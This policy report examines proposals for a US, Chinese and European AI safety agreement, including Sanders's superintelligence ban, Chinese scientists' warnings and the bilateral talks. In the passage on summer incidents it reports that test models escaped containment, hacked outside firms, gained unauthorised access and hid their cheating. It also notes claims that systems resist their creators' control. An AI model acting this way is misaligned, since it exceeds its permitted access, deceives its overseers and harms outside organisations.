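# A US, Chinese and European agreement on AI safety: the proposal and its obstacles

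## The proposal and the background to it

Some politicians, scientists and governments want the United States, China and Europe to agree on limits to the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence, and on ways to make the technology serve the public. As of 6 December 2026, there is no such agreement. Officials from the three have talked, and their governments have endorsed some general commitments, none of them legally binding.

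The idea's main advocate in American politics is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who ran for president in 2016 and 2020. On 29 April 2026 he chaired a panel of four researchers at the Capitol, titled *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. The panelists were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and two researchers who joined by video from China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

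An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic harm to humanity's future. All four speakers thought that the prominent warnings were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Those warnings include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated development well above 20%. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the speakers also agreed that loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is plausible if governments do nothing. This is a participant's account, as Xue is dean of I-AIIG.

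Krueger thought the companies could, within five years, build an AI that outperforms people at everything. Zeng was more worried about the systems already in use, which he said pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate what the technology understands. Xue complained that international governance is fragmented, and rejected the idea of a race between the US and China as an "inaccurate narrative". His proposal, which fell well short of a ban, was for "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks together. Sanders, closing the event, said he wanted to "take this issue all over the world and bring countries together", as governments had done over nuclear weapons and pandemics.

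Sanders chose the speakers, so Zeng and Xue may not represent a wider concern in China. But Xue is hard to dismiss as a fringe figure, because he chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

### From a panel to three demands

On 11 May, when Donald Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping, Senator Bernie Sanders's office issued *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. In it, Sanders asked the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines", which are AI behaviours or uses that the parties agree must never be allowed. He also asked them to ensure that AI models are "safe and effective", a phrase Americans know from drug regulation, and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

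Each of these is harder than the one before. Scientists can start drafting red lines before anyone signs an agreement, and model safety is largely a matter for each country's own law. Only the ban needs a treaty, and Sanders asked for progress on the ban without setting a date. He addressed only Trump and Xi, and others added Europe to the proposed agreement.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Sanders described it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to act beyond human control. Trump uses the word to mean AI in general. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that at the United Nations in September he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", and added that "whoever wins SI" wins. When Trump promises to stay ahead in superintelligence,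 he is not necessarily promising to build what Sanders wants to outlaw, though he has not ruled that out.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking the same ban abroad. In June, Sanders had proposed a separate bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies.

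The ban's first published definition of superintelligence set a low bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The industry calls an AI that only matches people artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* pointed out that OpenAI released a model named Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban would have covered a product OpenAI had just released. The full text came later that month. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI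 and jail violators*, describes it as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That definition is narrower, but it still doesn't require a system to be smarter than any human.

The pause would apply to systems trained using at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. Specialists call the number of calculations training compute and use it as a rough indicator of how capable a model is likely to be. The threshold is meant to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but not ordinary software. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. By outside estimates, the largest models had already passed this threshold in 2023, so it now covers many more than the newest few.

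The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. But a president or Congress that was slow to fill the department's posts would prolong the pause, whatever the state of the technology. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before developing it and get approval before releasing it to the public.

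Casar also highlighted what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics": the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that show these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because models that deceive people already exist, and a ban could cover them.

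Individuals who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the existing one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves the firm, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. The new department would work with the State Department on this. Congress can order diplomats to seek a ban, but China is free to refuse one. Export controls also put pressure on China, even though the ban needs its consent more than any other country's.

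Sanders and Casar tied all this to a series of incidents over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that more than a thousand agents were involved, and that they were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. The companies found and reported these breaches, so none was a full loss of control, but the breaches make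 it harder to argue that containment can be taken for granted.

Press reports disagree on whether and when the bill was formally introduced. MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September, but Sanders's own office called the legislation "forthcoming" that day. Stan reports that the two lawmakers introduced it on 23 September, but Roll Call used the word "unveiled" that afternoon and described the proposal as "as-yet unnumbered". Bills receive a number when they are introduced. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), for example, has been S. 4214 in the U.S. Senate's record since 25 March. No number for the superintelligence bill appears to have surfaced since September. The text has been published, but its formal status is unconfirmed. The question will soon be moot, because any bill that the present Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends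 on 3 January 2027.

### The opposition

Before the April panel began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was bringing in foreigners to lecture Americans on AI regulation. Bessent saw the danger in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to a post quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones. He told reporters that the two countries could compete and still cooperate on making AI safe, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

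That answers the complaint about who was invited, but it does less to answer Bessent's larger point, which has some merit. Whoever writes a global standard decides what every developer must do, and an American official has reason not to want a rival government to write it. But a standard written in Washington restrains Chinese developers only if China adopts it. Bessent's position therefore requires either Chinese consent, which would take some negotiation, or an American lead so large that Chinese models do not matter.

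The most concrete objection to the bill is that it would stop only one side. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, raised it in a statement on the day of the announcement (ITIF, 2026). He argued that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does", and that a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage while leaving the underlying risks in place. He also weighed benefits already visible in medicine, science and productivity against dangers he considers mostly speculative, and wanted safety research to continue alongside development.

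The bill is open to criticism on this point because its pause would start immediately, without waiting for China. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying something similar about a slowdown in February. Casar answered the industry that no other business gets to regulate itself by voluntary promises, which is a fair argument for domestic rules but has little bearing on China.

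Sanders answers with a historical precedent, telling the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan understood that he had to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and "work out a nuclear treaty that protected humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The precedent fits a mutual ban better than a pause that America begins alone. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 obliged both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles and admit each other's inspectors, and it followed an American deployment of new missiles in Europe. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, insisted that Washington must negotiate "from a position of strength". Like Sanders, he wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, but he declined to endorse the ban.

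Supporters of the bill reply that if the danger is a system nobody can control, a country gains nothing by building it first. Whatever China does, a country that stops at least removes the danger it was creating itself. How persuasive this is depends on how likely loss of control is, so a one-sided pause will seem prudent to someone who shares Tegmark's estimate and reckless to someone who shares Castro's. Some critics also think the talk of doom is a form of advertising for the AI companies and a distraction from the harm AI already does to people.

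Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of leading AI companies still endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Worry about AI crosses party lines, and Tegmark jokes about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, made a more modest request than Sanders, asking for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

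### Why these three

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's frontier models, with the Americans ahead. An agreement without both countries would fail to cover a large part of frontier development, and the country outside it would be free to cross any limit the other observed.

Europe's AI developers trail those in the US and China, so its claim to a seat rests on a market that few AI companies want to lose, a law that already binds anyone who sells there, and its hold on chipmaking equipment. The trade outlet Forkast reports that European regulators have used Article 91 of the AI Act to demand information from more than 30 AI companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so a limit on AI that relied on controlling chips would be hard to run without Dutch cooperation.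 Europe is not a single party, however, because Britain, which has its own ambitions in AI safety, is outside the European Union and its Act.

### Dialogue, commitment, treaty

People who call for "an agreement on AI" may mean any of several things, which differ in what a government has to give up. One is a dialogue, in which participants exchange information and views but make no promises. The April panel was a dialogue between private experts, and officials hold dialogues too.

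A political commitment is a public promise by governments that has no legal force. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, but they accepted no limit on what anyone could build. The prospect of embarrassment and lost trust sometimes deters governments from breaking such a promise, but a new government can drop it immediately.

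A treaty is harder to get because it creates obligations under international law. In the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty by 93 votes to 5. A president can also make binding executive agreements without that vote, though a successor can abandon them more easily. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and in the European Union the member states' governments conclude them, usually with the European Parliament's consent. A treaty can still fail after ratification if a party breaks it or leaves. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile.

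## What Chinese scientists say about existential risk, and who listens

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan had been warning about advanced AI for years before they joined Sanders's panel, and several of China's most eminent computer scientists have given similar warnings. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries and describes the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. The size and influence of this minority affect whether Beijing would want the kind of agreement Sanders has in mind.

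### Who has warned of what

Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI, has been the bluntest. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He added that people had not yet given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". That year he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told Sanders's panel that nobody has "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes these remarks in its evidence that China is open to a deal. The memo is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants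 superintelligence stopped.

Andrew Yao has more influence in China. He is the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). A year later, he told Jin that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

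Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and wondered whether humankind would have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. Xue, who studies policy rather than computing, is more measured. But he and Yao helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

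The heads of two state-backed laboratories also belong on the list. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain in 2015, long before the subject had any diplomatic value, and he signed the 2023 pause letter. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall that blocks foreign websites in China, wrote in 2020 that AI systems could fight human beings and bring disaster if they came to defend a "right to survive".

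They disagree about what to do. Huang has since said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang, Zhou and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Bo. That position is hard to reconcile with a pause, and harder with a permanent ban.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have made most of their joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the dialogues in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports them.

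Nineteen people signed the first statement, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, and four of them worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI. The signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They also asked governments to register models above a certain capability level and developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full text.

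The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, included people closer to power. The signatories were Xue; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu; the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Geoffrey Hinton, among others. The group agreed on a set of red lines and took them to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS, though a polite reception is weak evidence of a change in policy. In Venice that September, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international authorities that could prepare for emergencies.

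At its fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the group wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, a problem it had previously placed in the future. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists among the signatories a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a member of the national Politburo, met Hinton that week, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025).

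The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused instead on criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. In the statement published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predicted that groups with very few resources would acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and judged that some damage was now likely. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, among "the broader set of risks ahead".

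Over two and a half years, the scientists' deadline shrank from decades to a year, and the danger they put first changed from AI escaping its makers' control to people misusing it. This is partly because AI systems had become much better at hacking by 2026. Politics probably contributed too, since governments that disagree about superintelligence can still agree that terrorists should not have a state's weapons. When Washington and Beijing announced talks on AI in May, Scott Bessent described the aim as stopping powerful models from reaching non-state actors. A deal on misuse is easier to reach than Sanders's ban, and it would let both countries build the systems he wants to outlaw.

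The London statement also makes an awkward demand of China. The signatories wanted developers to test the most capable models before release and delay them where necessary, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought this especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of such models. In February 2025, Fu Ying had defended open models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes faults easier to find, although she accepted that it may leave models more vulnerable to misuse.

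### How widely the concern is shared

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed each of the first four IDAIS statements and attended the fifth meeting, so the series is better evidence of a small group's persistence than of the views of Chinese scientists as a whole. Collections of quotations have a similar bias. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are.

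Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of Chinese AI researchers on existential risk. The closest is a poll of students and scholars in AI-related fields by Zeng's own Center for Long-term AI. In it, 76% thought "strong AI", a loose term covering both human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. The question did not measure whether they feared it.

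The best-documented evidence concerns students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, through online forums open only to current students.

| Statement or proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| AI should be regulated by the Chinese government | 85% | 6% |
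| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| Pause the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race | 17% | 64% |

These students wanted regulation and cooperation with America, but few feared extinction. When asked to rank the likely causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet when Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Many of them may see existential risk from AI as unlikely but serious.

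The answers on regulation and on working with America call for some caution, because both match the government's position and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Students at two elite universities also don't represent the whole country, and the survey is more than two years old, which is a long time in AI.

Surveys show that the wider public in China is more optimistic about AI than the public in the United States. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus*, more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, asked roughly 950 Chinese respondents whether machines must never decide over life and death without human control. The average answer was 5.5 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly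 agree). But the same sample leaned towards approving of a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved, rating its appropriateness at 5.0 out of 7. People may support human control in principle but accept less of it when the machine is protecting them.

Censorship makes Chinese optimism about AI harder to interpret. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that Chinese officials are promoting AI as a source of economic growth and may be silencing pessimists, and that censors removed online posts about self-driving car crashes. Asterisk raises a different doubt, that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, eagerness to adopt a technology may be a form of fear.

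Prominent Chinese scientists who call the risk nonsense are hard to find in print, possibly because people who think a danger is imaginary seldom write about it. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, comes closest to that view. "We have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said in 2022, but he was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, not about machines taking power. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons and was more worried about deepfake fraud. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the problems he emphasises.

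A preference for nearer problems is not unique to China. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK survey that did not focus on China, found that only 3% of researchers named an out-of-control AI as their greatest worry.

### From the scientists to the state

Chinese officials wrote about controlling AI before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". An advisory body chaired by Xue had drafted them. The rules that China actually enforced in those years covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, from 2023, generative AI.

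In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". *The Economist* called this Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the doomers seriously, in a passage that MIRI quotes in an earlier edition of its memo. But the party's own explanation, as Singer and colleagues point out, referred to risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A provincial official writing in the *People's Daily* did call, though, for research on the controllability of large general-purpose models.

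The language has become more direct since then. After a study session on AI in April 2025, the Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026 Xi used the scientists' own terms when he told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure AI always remains under human control. Neither he nor the Politburo named a level of risk at which a developer would have to stop.

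The AI Safety Governance Framework gives more detail. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version in September 2024. That version listed the risk of an AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles, and the framework has since reached version 3.0. The first two versions were guidance for companies and writers of technical standards, and carried no penalties.

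Foreign-policy specialists have also raised the risk of losing control of AI. Shortly before Trump's visit in May 2026, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay and also cites Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two countries should assess together. Both the think tank and Sun write for people who advise the government, though neither speaks for it.

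### China's answer to the safety institutes

After the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Yao, Xue and Zeng helped to build it. Fu Ying announced it in English in the *South China Morning Post* and wrote that it had government support.

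Its founders asked for international agreement on red lines, and for early warnings about systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version of their document has an equivalent phrase, so they did not use the word "existential" only for foreign readers. The group's name does differ between the two languages, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

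In June 2025, Singer and colleagues described the association's main job as representing China abroad and advising the government. It did not test models. It had no visible staff or budget and no Chinese-language website, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Its relationship to the state and its value to American officials were both unclear. Washington had already put BAAI, a member of the association, on a trade blacklist.

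### What *anquan* covers

Anyone negotiating with China about "AI safety" has to deal with the fact that Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in protection against enemies. The Communist Party also uses the word for protecting its own rule, and much of China's regulation of AI *anquan* has been about controlling what chatbots say.

TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI contain both meanings. One passage calls for caution with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", wording similar to that of IDAIS statements. Other passages cover content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power. The rules on content are far more exact than the call for caution. A company must suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a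 day.

A Chinese company that reports passing a safety assessment may therefore have shown mainly that its model avoids politically sensitive topics. State-linked evaluators test for outputs that harm the national image as well as for advice on making dangerous chemicals, and Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of that work sometimes unclear. This ambiguity about what "safety" covers could let governments sign the same agreement but enforce different rules. American legislators would also have good reason to reject a shared standard that included censorship.

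Chinese scholars also complain that AI security is defined too loosely. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to it becoming "an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI", open-source models and scientific exchange. Experts from both countries have begun to work on the problem in unofficial talks, known as Track 2 dialogues. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes that the agenda ranges from loss of control to clarifying terms, and that many experts on both sides share similar concerns.

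### What developers promise and test

Chinese companies have signed both international and domestic AI safety commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined an international set of commitments, promising to define the risks that would trigger protective measures. 01.AI and MiniMax followed in Paris. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version drawn up by an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), among the first signatories of an international appeal for red lines.

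The research behind these promises is uneven. The Shanghai AI Laboratory produces much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, but BAAI, whose chairman wants stronger safeguards, has not produced much safety research. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also expresses scepticism about SafeWork-R1, a Shanghai model that Zhou's laboratory presents as safe by design, because its training methods do not obviously differ from the usual ones. Corvino and Li found in 2024 that Beijing had not yet made any major investment in safety research.

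*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is the most recent statement from this community. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the report in November. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax were among its members and contributors. Qiao and colleagues define "catastrophic and existential risks" mainly as loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

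But they put other problems first. They argue that crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems are already doing harm, whereas nobody understands well enough what would trigger an existential disaster. They leave out military AI and add that their conclusions do not represent any institution or country. A company that lent staff to the project has not promised to follow the advice.

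### Conviction or diplomacy

The scientists' warnings do not look like propaganda meant to win Beijing a place in international talks or persuade the Americans to slow down. Most of the remarks by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo were in Chinese, often at events with entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Some experts may still speak up because they like to appear far-sighted, and others may leave things unsaid because prudent people in China do not contradict settled party policy.

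Diplomacy better explains the government's involvement. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincere, but that the state probably backed them mainly to take part in international discussions. Economic growth was the leadership's immediate priority. A plan from August 2025 leaves little room for a pause, since it aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

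Still, a government can adopt an idea for diplomatic reasons and later find a use for it at home. China already requires companies to test consumer AI products before release. When Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, discussed these requirements in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, they were stronger than anything in American law. Regulators designed the tests largely around content, but they could add tests for deception or self-replication without building a new system. Doing so would be much better evidence of the scientists' influence than another speech.

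Outsiders would then need some way to check the results. Dong Ting, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, wrote in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that the apparent consensus about risk at international conferences "masks a profound paradox". Dong later discussed the distrust between the two governments in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and conceded that from Washington's point of view a safety pledge without external verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be".

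## Talks between the US and Chinese governments

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI, without Europe, on and off since May 2024. Official talks like these, known as Track 1 dialogue, can commit governments to action, which meetings of scientists cannot. So far they have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a formal dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, which each government would use to alert the other to a serious AI incident. There is also a promise about military AI, though the only evidence for it seems to be one American official's account.

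### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Arranging the talks took another six months. According to VOV World, the first AI dialogue was among the points that Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, agreed on in April 2024.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

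Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the talks failed because the two sides sent different kinds of people with different aims. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese brought mainly foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, though Yang's team also included officials from the science and industry ministries. But the American specialists in model testing had no authority to approve more chip sales to China, and a diplomat from the North America desk was poorly qualified to compare ways of testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

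The meeting would have failed even with better staffing, because China had little safety testing of its own to discuss in 2024 and Washington would not relax chip controls in return for safety promises. The two governments agreed that August to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but none took place before Biden left office.

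### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi achieved more than their officials had when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 and had been asking China and Russia to match it, so China's commitment was the new development.

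The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries remain free to put AI into the systems that interpret satellite and radar warnings, or into software that drafts options for a president. A leader with ten minutes to respond could make the decision himself and still depend entirely on what the software showed him. Some later reports described the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes well beyond what Biden and Xi said. The statement has no legal force and includes no way to check compliance, and Biden left office nine weeks after it was made.

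### Beijing, May 2026

Official talks on AI then lapsed until an American model alarmed both governments. That model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and the company released it only to selected organisations in April 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel like those it had with China in other sensitive areas, but that what form it would take and how formal it would be were still undecided.

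After Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments. Brookings (2026), which reports both statements, considered the agreement a significant result that had received too little attention. It was still only an agreement to talk, and the two governments described its purpose differently.

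The talks took four months to arrange. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials aimed to hold them before Xi's visit to Washington. These would be the first US-China talks on AI under Trump.

### New York, September 2026

The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short official report in China Daily, is almost entirely about trade despite its headline, with one sentence on AI at the end.

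A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The same round dealt with tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of a trade truce. Officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

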